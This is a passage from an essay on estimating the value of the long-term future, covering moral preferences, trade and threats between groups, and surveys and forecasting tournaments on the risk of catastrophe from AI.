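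For example, let U = 10 ln *x* + *y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral aims, both in millions of dollars. Her next million adds about 10/*x* to U if she spends it on herself and 1 if she spends it on moral aims, so she spends her first $10 million on herself and the rest on moral aims. With $5 million she gives nothing, and with $1 billion she gives 99%. If she cared a hundred times less about moral aims, she would spend her first $1 billion on herself, but with $1 trillion she would still give 99.9%. Forethought expects that after advanced AI, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today.

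However, selfish preferences can be linear too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to herself. Suppose the person with weak moral preferences also values shrines, so that U = 10 ln *x* + 0.01*y* + 0.02*z*, where *z* is what she spends on them. She then spends $500 million on herself, everything else on shrines, and nothing on moral aims, however rich she becomes. A weak moral preference is enough only if she has no stronger preference that is also linear.

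Competition can use up unlimited resources in a similar way. The desire to be the richest person alive disappears once you are, but if many people have it, they can go on competing forever.

Moral spending may also do little good, because a person's moral aims may be wrong. The function g measures only how much she cares about those aims. She could spend her fortune on what Forethought describes as endless temples to a favoured god.

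MacAskill and Moorhouse take today's billionaires as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that billionaires save most of their income, so gifts may be 20–50% of what they spend. The evidence is even weaker than the 6% suggests, because we don't know what the savings will eventually pay for.

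Altruists might also come to own a larger share of the world's wealth over time, because people who care about future generations have a reason to save instead of consuming. But patient people can be selfish or wrong about morality, and this shift may be too slow to matter if people make the most important decisions soon.

### If a minority trades with everyone else

Forethought considers trade the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. Only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, would have to hold the right view and devote most of their resources to it. They could then trade with people who want different things.

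Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians could take the other 20 billion or so galaxies, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Trade also works when the same resources can serve two aims. If one group values only bliss and another only wisdom, an equal split gives each group half of what it could have had. A shared society of people who are both blissful and wise might give each 90%. Advanced AI could help find such deals and enforce them between groups that don't trust each other.

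Trade helps much less when both groups have linear views and each wants to use every galaxy in its own very specific way. *F* then depends mainly on how much the people with the right view own. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, about 1% of people with linear preferences are altruists. Even if everyone without linear preferences gave up the distant galaxies for little in return, and all the altruists agreed on the right view, *F* would be only about 0.01.

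Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. He loses the resources if he gives in, and the animals may suffer if he refuses.

Even a few threats could make the future much worse if they are carried out, depending on how much more bad things count than good ones. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats and use the other 99% perfectly. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If bad counts 100 times as much, it is worth −0.01. In draft work that allows for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads like suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods like happiness. At those weights, the future is worth between 0.89 and 0.95. But if people use only a tenth of all resources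 well, the same threats reduce its value from 0.10 to 0.06 at a weight of 4, and to 0 at a weight of 10.

Forethought combines trade and threats with the theories of value as follows.

| Correct theory of value | Mostly-great future if people carry out some threats? | If nobody does? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bad doesn't count much more than good | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bad counts much more | Unlikely | Likely |
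| Bounded, separate aggregation | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bad doesn't count much more than good | Uncertain, but unlikely if other linear views want different uses of resources | The same |
| Linear, bad counts much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The last column seems too optimistic about separate aggregation. On that view, a single bad star system can remove most of a settled universe's value. Even without threats, trade would have to get rid of nearly all the cruelty, neglect and accidents in 10^22 star systems.

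Concentrated power makes trade less likely to work. If one person in a thousand would come to hold the right view, a population of a million contains about a thousand of them, but a ruling group of ten has only a 1% chance of containing one. On a linear view with no gains from trade, concentration doesn't change *F* if the rulers are a random sample, because a 1% chance of controlling a tenth of the resources is worth the same as a certain 0.1%. Concentration lowers *F* when a small minority could have bargained for much more than its share, or when the people who seize power are worse than average.

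A majority could also ban things that only a minority values, or a government could make its decisions permanent before people have time to reflect or trade. Forethought describes how AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly, storing backups and checking their goals against the originals. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so the first owners could keep them forever. A dictator could take power without this technology and use his first ten years to secure another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive within that time.

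But waiting to bargain also has a drawback. People who bargain now might be satisfied with comfort and security and leave distant galaxies to others. Once they have all the comfort they want, they may care about every additional galaxy.

### If people get there by pursuing other aims

Humanity has become much richer mainly because people tried to enrich themselves and their families, and found they could do so by cooperating. Self-interest might produce a mostly-great future in a similar way. Forethought thinks this is most plausible if the value of the future is the total wellbeing in it and having a good experience makes people believe that the experience is good. People who sought the best life for themselves would then tend to discover the same experiences.

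Even then, the best experiences might be possible only for minds very different from ours. People who want a better life for themselves have little reason to create such minds or to create additional happy people, and they may have a selfish reason to create unhappy ones, such as digital servants.

People could also create some value as a by-product of other plans, since almost any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, which may be good in themselves. But people who want these things only as a means may produce far less of them than people who value them for their own sake, just as someone who buys books to be well read will end up with far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Forethought concludes that wanting good things only as a means could make the future very good in absolute terms but probably not mostly great. That conclusion assumes that only a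 narrow range of futures is mostly great. On an easygoing view, a very good future may already be mostly great.

### Two clusters or a continuous range

Bostrom's suggestion that good-enough civilisations would approach the optimal track implies a much higher *F*. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi for Forethought, interprets this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. It compares this to gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If nearly every surviving civilisation approached the optimal track, *F* might be 0.95. With *S* at 0.8, the scale ratio would then be about 0.2, so survival would be the larger problem.

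Dichotomy is the general claim that the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". On this view, nearly all the probability is in two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value, and nothing we do can move a future outside them.

MacAskill and Assadi object that a permanent dictator could create almost any kind of society. He might never want to do what is best, and he could avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind. An upper limit on value would support Dichotomy only if the limit was low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't already close to it.

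They think two other objections are more general. The first is that groups with different values may divide the universe. On a linear view, its value could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how much of it goes to people who use it well. The second is that we are unsure which distribution is right, and averaging a distribution that has two clusters with one that is spread out gives a spread-out distribution. They admit that the second objection is too quick, because the two clusters could still dominate if the best futures are far better in the cases where Dichotomy is true.

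Some commenters on *Against Maxipok* defended versions of Dichotomy. One suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and should count as existential catastrophes. This is easier to believe than the strict version, but it is partly a choice of definition, since a future worth 0.08 counts as survival under Forethought's cutoff.

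Another argued that dividing the universe among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because their differences would average out. Suppose there are 10,000 equal territories, and each has an independent 10% chance of being used perfectly and otherwise produces nothing. The total value will almost certainly be between 0.09 and 0.11, so the future is worth either about 0.1 or, if humanity goes extinct, nothing. That gives two clusters, but *F* is still only 0.1. Anything that raised every territory's chance to 20% would also move the upper cluster to about 0.2, doubling the value of the future.

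Grilo (2022), in *How binary is longterm value?*, shows that distributions with the same average can have different shapes. He plots several beta distributions for the value of the future, including futures in which humanity goes extinct, all with a mean of 0.5. When both parameters are 1, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and 80% of futures fall between 0.1 and 0.9. When both are 0.1, only about 19% fall in that range, and the rest are close to 0 or 1.

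In the discussion, William Kiely defended a nearly binary distribution. He expects the largest economy descended from ours to produce either about 10^42 trillion dollars a year or less than 10^15 trillion, and thinks anything in between is much less likely. He argued that it is hard to make a plausible forecast that isn't roughly binary when the possible values span so many orders of magnitude. Grilo replied that a smooth distribution can cover all of them.

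A simple example supports Grilo. Suppose the value of the future is equally likely to fall in each of the 22 factor-of-ten ranges between 10^-22 and 1. About 91% of futures are then worth less than 0.01 and only 1.4% are mostly great (worth more than 0.5), so a chart of them would show a spike at zero and a thin tail. But the expected value is about 0.02, and half of it comes from futures worth less than 0.5. Kiely's conclusion therefore depends on the gap in the middle of his forecast, and he didn't explain why he reported that gap.

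Zach Stein-Perlman took a stronger position, giving a substantial probability to a future at least 99% as good as the best possible one, and almost all the remaining probability to futures near zero. Charlie Guthmann objected that this would require a single society with the right values to control everything within reach, or every society to share those values. Stein-Perlman answered that he expects strong coordination. But coordination would only make a shared plan easier to carry out, whether or not the plan was good.

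### From a distribution to *F*, including futures worse than extinction

To get *F* from a distribution, we multiply the value of each kind of surviving future by its probability and add the results. The figures below are only an illustration.

| Surviving future | Probability | Average value | Contribution to *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people aim for what is best | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| A minority makes a very good bargain | 10% | 0.4 | 0.040 |
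| A minority controls a small share of resources | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Nobody aims for what is best | 60% | 0.005 | 0.003 |

*F* is about 0.10, although more than half of surviving futures are worth only 0.005. The two best kinds of future have a combined probability of 15% but contribute 85% of *F*. If *S* is 0.8, the scale ratio is about 36.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a future in which people, or whatever replaces them, produce suffering as efficiently as the best feasible future produces happiness. We multiply the other probabilities by 0.99 so that the total is still 100%. If suffering counts the same as happiness, this future is worth −1. If suffering counts 4 or 10 times as much, the two ends of MacAskill's draft range, it is worth −4 or −10.

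| Weight on suffering | *F* | Scale ratio when *S* is 0.8 | Chance of the worst future that makes *F* zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 41 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 0.059 | 63 | 2.5% |
| 10 | −0.0005 | None, because survival does harm | 1.0% |

At a weight of 4, a 1% chance of the worst future reduces *F* by about two-fifths. Replacing that future with the original mix would add about 0.033 to the expected value of the whole future, nearly three times as much as guaranteeing survival would.

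MacAskill still suspects that increasing the good is generally a higher priority than preventing such suffering, though he is far from certain. One reason is that he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that the essays say little about futures worse than extinction to keep the argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thinks such futures are very unlikely. A reader there argued that our descendants will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. That seems too strong, because even if beings with unfamiliar values cared little about what we value, it wouldn't follow that they were as likely to create suffering as happiness.

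One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought the far future was very unlikely to contain large numbers of lives not worth living, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately to threaten altruists. But the argument only covers beings who can end their lives, and animals or digital minds that belong to someone else may not be able to.

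There is little evidence for choosing between possible distributions of the future's value. OscarD (2024) sketches three in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*: one with a significant chance of terrible futures, one in which good futures vary enormously in value, and one with nearly all the probability on extinction or a moderately good future. He has found no particularly strong arguments for any of them, and his impression is that people mostly rely on intuition.

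## What surveys of AI researchers have found

There is more evidence about *S* than about *F*, because several groups have asked AI researchers how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe. Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish in top AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest of these surveys, which the researchers answered in December 2024.

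AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

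The median answer to the same question was 5% in 2023, little more than a year earlier, but opinion probably changed much less than this doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. If only two researchers in a hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median across the three versions would have been below 10%. The mean doesn't jump in this way, and it rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

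### A question with five answers

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked a broader question in a 2012–2013 survey, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and asked how good or bad its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Each respondent divided 100% between five answers: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad.

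AI Impacts has kept the question almost unchanged but asks about more capable machines. Müller and Bostrom define HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI exists only when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except tasks like serving on a jury, where being human is an advantage in itself. Baobao Zhang and co-authors asked a similar question in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, about machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker.

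The description of the worst answer also changed. Müller and Bostrom explained "extremely bad" as existential catastrophe, which is close to the meaning of failing to survive in the formula for *S*. AI Impacts instead gives human extinction as an example, so respondents must decide for themselves whether a permanent dictatorship is bad enough to count.

The surveys went to different groups of people:

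| Survey | People invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | People at conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 | 31% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and co-authors, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 17% |
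| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at the same six | 1,580 | 10% |

The next table gives the probabilities respondents assigned to the five outcomes. The 2023 figures come from the 2,704 people who answered this question in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

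| Survey | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, mean | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| AI Impacts 2016, median | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| AI Impacts 2022, median | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| AI Impacts 2022, mean | 24% | 26% | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| AI Impacts 2023, median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
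| AI Impacts 2023, mean | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

The medians in a row don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and different people are in the middle each time. For "extremely bad", the mean is much higher than the median because a few people give very high probabilities. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%, for example, the median is 5% and the mean is 9.2%, which almost exactly matches the 2023 results. Neither figure alone represents the view of AI researchers, because the median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, while the mean gives one person who answers 90% as much influence as eighteen who answer 5%.

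Müller and Bostrom's mean of 18% for the worst outcome is twice the 2023 figure, partly because of whom they invited. People at the conferences on general AI gave it 24% on average and those at the theory conference 18%, and together they made up about two-thirds of the respondents. The most-cited authors gave it 8% and the Greek association's members 6%. These last two groups had only 29 and 26 respondents, but their answers are much closer to those in the later surveys of conference authors.

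The median for the worst outcome has been 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys in the table. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and co-authors found a median of 2% with a similar question. Using 2% instead of 5% would raise the scale ratio from 171 to 441 if AI were the only danger and *F* were 0.1.

Answers can also change while the median stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same year, the date by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about its effects, at least by this measure.

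### High hopes and serious fears in the same people

The 2023 survey shows most clearly how individual researchers weigh both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

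Altogether, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, and AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. The averages alone could not have shown this, since a mean of 9% could also have come from a field in which one researcher in eleven was certain of disaster and everyone else was certain of safety.

Respondents gave "extremely good" a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, so on average they thought it about two and a half times as likely as "extremely bad". The median had been 20% in 2016. An extremely good outcome in the survey could be far from a best feasible future, so two researchers could give identical answers and disagree completely about *F*. This makes the 23% a poor basis for estimating *F*. AI Impacts gives the example of "rapid growth in human flourishing", and common-sense utopia would easily qualify. If every extremely good outcome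 were a common-sense utopia, then at the mean probability of 23% these outcomes would add about 0.18 to the expected value of the future if such a utopia is worth 0.8, but only 0.000023 if it is worth 0.0001.

The middle answers are even harder to place on the scale from 0 to 1. The question is about the impact of HLMI, so a natural reading of "more or less neutral" is that the future would be about as good as it would have been without HLMI, which could be very good or poor. HLMI could also be bad on balance because it makes a wonderful future slightly less wonderful, and the result would still be much better than extinction. Only the worst answer has an example, human extinction, that matches a fixed point on the scale.

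### How much the wording matters

The 2023 survey also included three direct questions about extinction and disempowerment, each given to a different random group of respondents. The table compares the answers to these questions with those for the worst of the five outcomes.

| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run impact | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
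| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

If humanity goes extinct because it can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the event in the last row can't be more likely than the one in the second row. Yet its median is twice as high. AI Impacts got the same two medians in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent need have been inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that people judge an outcome more probable when the question describes how it could happen.

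The first row also shows that the average probability was much lower on the question with five outcomes, though nearly everyone who answered a direct question answered that one too. Part of the difference may come from the mention of disempowerment, which some people might not count as extremely bad. The format could also explain some of it. Someone who has to divide 100% between five outcomes must leave room for the other four when judging any one of them, whereas someone asked only about extinction isn't prompted to consider the alternatives.

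We can't tell from this which format is more accurate. People who have to fill five boxes may be reluctant to leave any empty, which could pull their answers toward an even split of 20% each. This pull would raise the answer of someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and lower that of someone who thinks it is 50%.

Questions about timing show even larger effects. In 2023, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argued that the contrast makes no sense and that we should mostly disregard the later date, except to compare it with past and future answers to similar questions. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Some respondents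 may have thought about when employers would adopt the technology instead of when it would be feasible, and answering questions about particular jobs first may also have affected their answers about all occupations. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

The forecasts also depended on whether the survey fixed the year or the probability. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by certain years gave a 50% date 34 years away, while those asked for the year in which the probability would reach a certain level gave one 17 years away. AI Impacts weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the combined date partly depends on that choice.

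Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a more political version of the framing criticism. It objects that asking researchers for the probability of extinction encourages the idea that AI is an existential threat. The article connects this concern with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI. Critics say the movement's focus on speculative scenarios draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

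AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the framing criticism partly by pointing to the four versions of the question. The median is at least 5% for all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. However, all four mention extinction, so they can't show what researchers would say if nobody had raised it. The question with five outcomes is the best defence against the criticism, because it gives equal prominence to extremely good and extremely bad futures, and the median for the worst outcome is still 5%.

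### People who didn't answer

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 38% of the 2,704 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcome. With that many answers, the figure would be accurate to within about two percentage points if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers. But the response rate was only 15%, even though the survey offered respondents $50, and people who answered may differ from people who didn't.

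Because some of the invited researchers didn't answer, the share of all those invited who would have given 10% or more is uncertain. From nonresponse alone, it could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would have done so, to about 91%, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is plausible, so a better question is how much more willing to answer the worried researchers would have to be. Let *k* be their response rate divided by everyone else's. If their share of the respondents is *p*, their share of everyone invited is

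*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.38, the result is about 23% if *k* is 2 and about 17% if *k* is 3. So even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, about one researcher in six would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

It would be surprising if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. AI Impacts presented the survey as being about progress in AI, which gave worried researchers no obvious reason to be much keener to take part, and the payment gave people without strong opinions a reason to respond too. AI Impacts also checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to respond, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could only compare researchers by characteristics such as where they work, because the opinions of those who didn't respond are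 unknown.

In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter rejected the survey as evidence because of its 15% response rate. Another answered that the response rate didn't seriously undermine the main conclusions. The second commenter seems right about the broad finding that many researchers take the risk seriously, but even a moderate bias matters for estimating *S*.

The low response rate is a bigger problem in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts uses to find people. They would be underrepresented even if everyone invited had answered.

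Interviews with company researchers can't fill the gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes the non-profit Palisade Research's interviews with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people from safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some people with inside experience are very worried, but not how common that view is among their colleagues.

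The mix of respondents can affect a survey's results even if nobody's opinion influences whether they answer. In 2023, researchers who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than those who had studied elsewhere, so a survey's forecast depends on how many of each group it reaches. Grace and colleagues found that adding four conferences and journals to the original two had no notable effect on opinion, which makes that change a less likely source of bias.

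### Whether AI researchers are good at this kind of forecast

Knowing how to build AI systems may not help much with predicting their long-run effects. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know the technology and how it has progressed, but may lack forecasting experience and expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI. They describe the answers as one piece of evidence, not a reliable guide to the truth.

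According to the news site Breezy Scroll, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University thinks surveys like these have a poor track record, and research from 2012 found that experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's.

The surveys also give reasons to doubt that researchers' forecasts are firm. From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. This doesn't show that the newer date is wrong, because researchers should change their minds when they learn something important. But if the newer date is sensible, the earlier ones were far off, even though the researchers who gave them were just as expert.

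Forecasts of what HLMI will do to humanity are harder still. A researcher can draw on her work to judge how difficult it will be to control a very capable system, but she also has to judge whether governments will regulate such systems, whether companies will compete recklessly and what people will do with enormous power. She has no track record of forecasting HLMI's effects, because no one has built it, and if humanity went extinct, no one could check her forecast. Forecasters with proven records on short-range questions tend to give lower figures, but they have no record on this question either.

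It may also be a mistake to ask for a probability at all. An actuary can say that 5% of houses in an area flood in a given decade because she has counted them, but there is no comparable set of civilisations that have built HLMI. A respondent who answers 5% may be giving a considered estimate, or may only mean that the outcome is unlikely but can't be ruled out. The survey doesn't show which the respondent meant, and someone who meant the second could easily have written 1% or 10%.

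The answers still contain some information. Someone who writes 5% is expressing a different view from someone who writes 0%, as about a quarter of respondents did for the worst outcome in 2022. Grace thinks the general belief in "a non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the exact percentage. That is a reasonable reading, but the formula for the scale ratio requires a number. We can be confident that many AI researchers think the risk is worth taking seriously and still not know whether to use 2%, 5% or 15%.

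Researchers' poor forecasting skill doesn't justify assuming that the risk is near zero. If they know little about the long-run effects of AI, their estimates could be too low as easily as too high. We should therefore give less weight to the surveys and more to other evidence, whether it suggests a higher or a lower risk.

### Asking what researchers worry about

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, rather than asking for the probability of an extinction scenario described to them. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This seems to contradict a survey in which about half of researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

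The difference could come partly from who answered. AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, which makes its results at least as vulnerable to non-response bias as AI Impacts' own. But a better explanation is that the surveys measure different things. A researcher can believe that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about false information, because she thinks that problem is certain and already getting worse. If she can name only one main concern, her answer won't mention extinction.

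The 2024 AI Impacts survey supports this explanation because it included both kinds of question. When researchers considered possible problems over the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figures were lower for powerful AI with badly set goals (46%) and AI causing a catastrophe (43%). Yet the median probability researchers gave to extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%. Researchers can therefore worry more about other problems and still give extinction a substantial probability.

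The London result is still useful evidence about framing because it shows that most AI researchers don't think of existential risk first when nobody mentions it. The AI Impacts figures therefore don't measure how much researchers think about the subject. For *S*, however, we need the probability of a catastrophe, which a list of main concerns doesn't provide.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each choose three top concerns from 24 kinds of risk over the years 2025 to 2030. Their choices were widely spread. The most common was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. The choices evidently depended on more than how severe the experts thought each risk would be, since overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth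 in severity.

Other surveys ask people to choose the single outcome they expect. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Of those polled, 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly good or very good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

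That 9.7% is close to the average probability of 9% that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave to extremely bad outcomes, but the two figures aren't comparable. If all 103 researchers in the poll had put the chance of disaster at 9% and the chance of a good outcome at 91%, none would have chosen "extremely negative". If the ten who did choose it each thought disaster had a 60% chance, and the other 93 thought it had a 20% chance, the average probability would be about 24%. The poll can't distinguish between these cases because respondents didn't report how confident they were. With only 103 respondents, random error alone could also move the 9.7% by almost six percentage points in either direction.

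## What forecasting panels and existential-risk specialists estimate

AI researchers know the technology but may be poor forecasters, so it helps to compare their answers with those of two other groups: people with good forecasting records, and specialists in existential risk. The latest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked about a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. For catastrophes caused by AI, the panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress in AI. These are the median expert's answers:

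| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%.

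Combining the two rows into one forecast requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The institute originally reported a 23% probability for the rapid scenario, but commenters on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the 23% was actually the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would later say the rapid scenario best matched reality. The institute then corrected its report. If actual progress falls between slow and rapid, the overall figure for 2100 should be between 2% and 10%.

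These forecasts are a poor guide to *S* by themselves. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, and civilisation might recover completely. But a permanent dictatorship could destroy most of the future's value without killing anyone. The experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, a danger that forecasts of deaths don't include. The institute's summary of the survey has no figure for extinction, and the institute's most detailed forecasts of extinction are from 2022.

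### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Its organisers included Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce better forecasts than either group could make alone.

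*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups, where they could revise their forecasts after a discussion. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

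The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped others forecast better. For later dates, participants also predicted each other's forecasts and earned rewards for accurate predictions.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said his team had split its questions about existential catastrophe into two kinds, "catastrophe" and "extinction". "Catastrophe" meant the same as in the 2026 survey, and "extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

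The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the last four rows, the experts are specialists in the cause concerned. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its discussion, the AI figures from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and the pathogen figures from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

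| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for every cause, and the relative gap is much larger for extinction than for catastrophe. If extinction were the only way to fail and *F* were 0.1, the scale ratio would be 891 using the superforecasters' 1% and 141 using the experts' 6%. The gap also matters for more practical decisions. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate whether faster science does more good than harm, given that it could make engineered pandemics easier to cause. He calculated that the experts' estimate of annual extinction risk was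 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, speeding up science is a mistake on the experts' forecasts if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for speeding up science to be a mistake.

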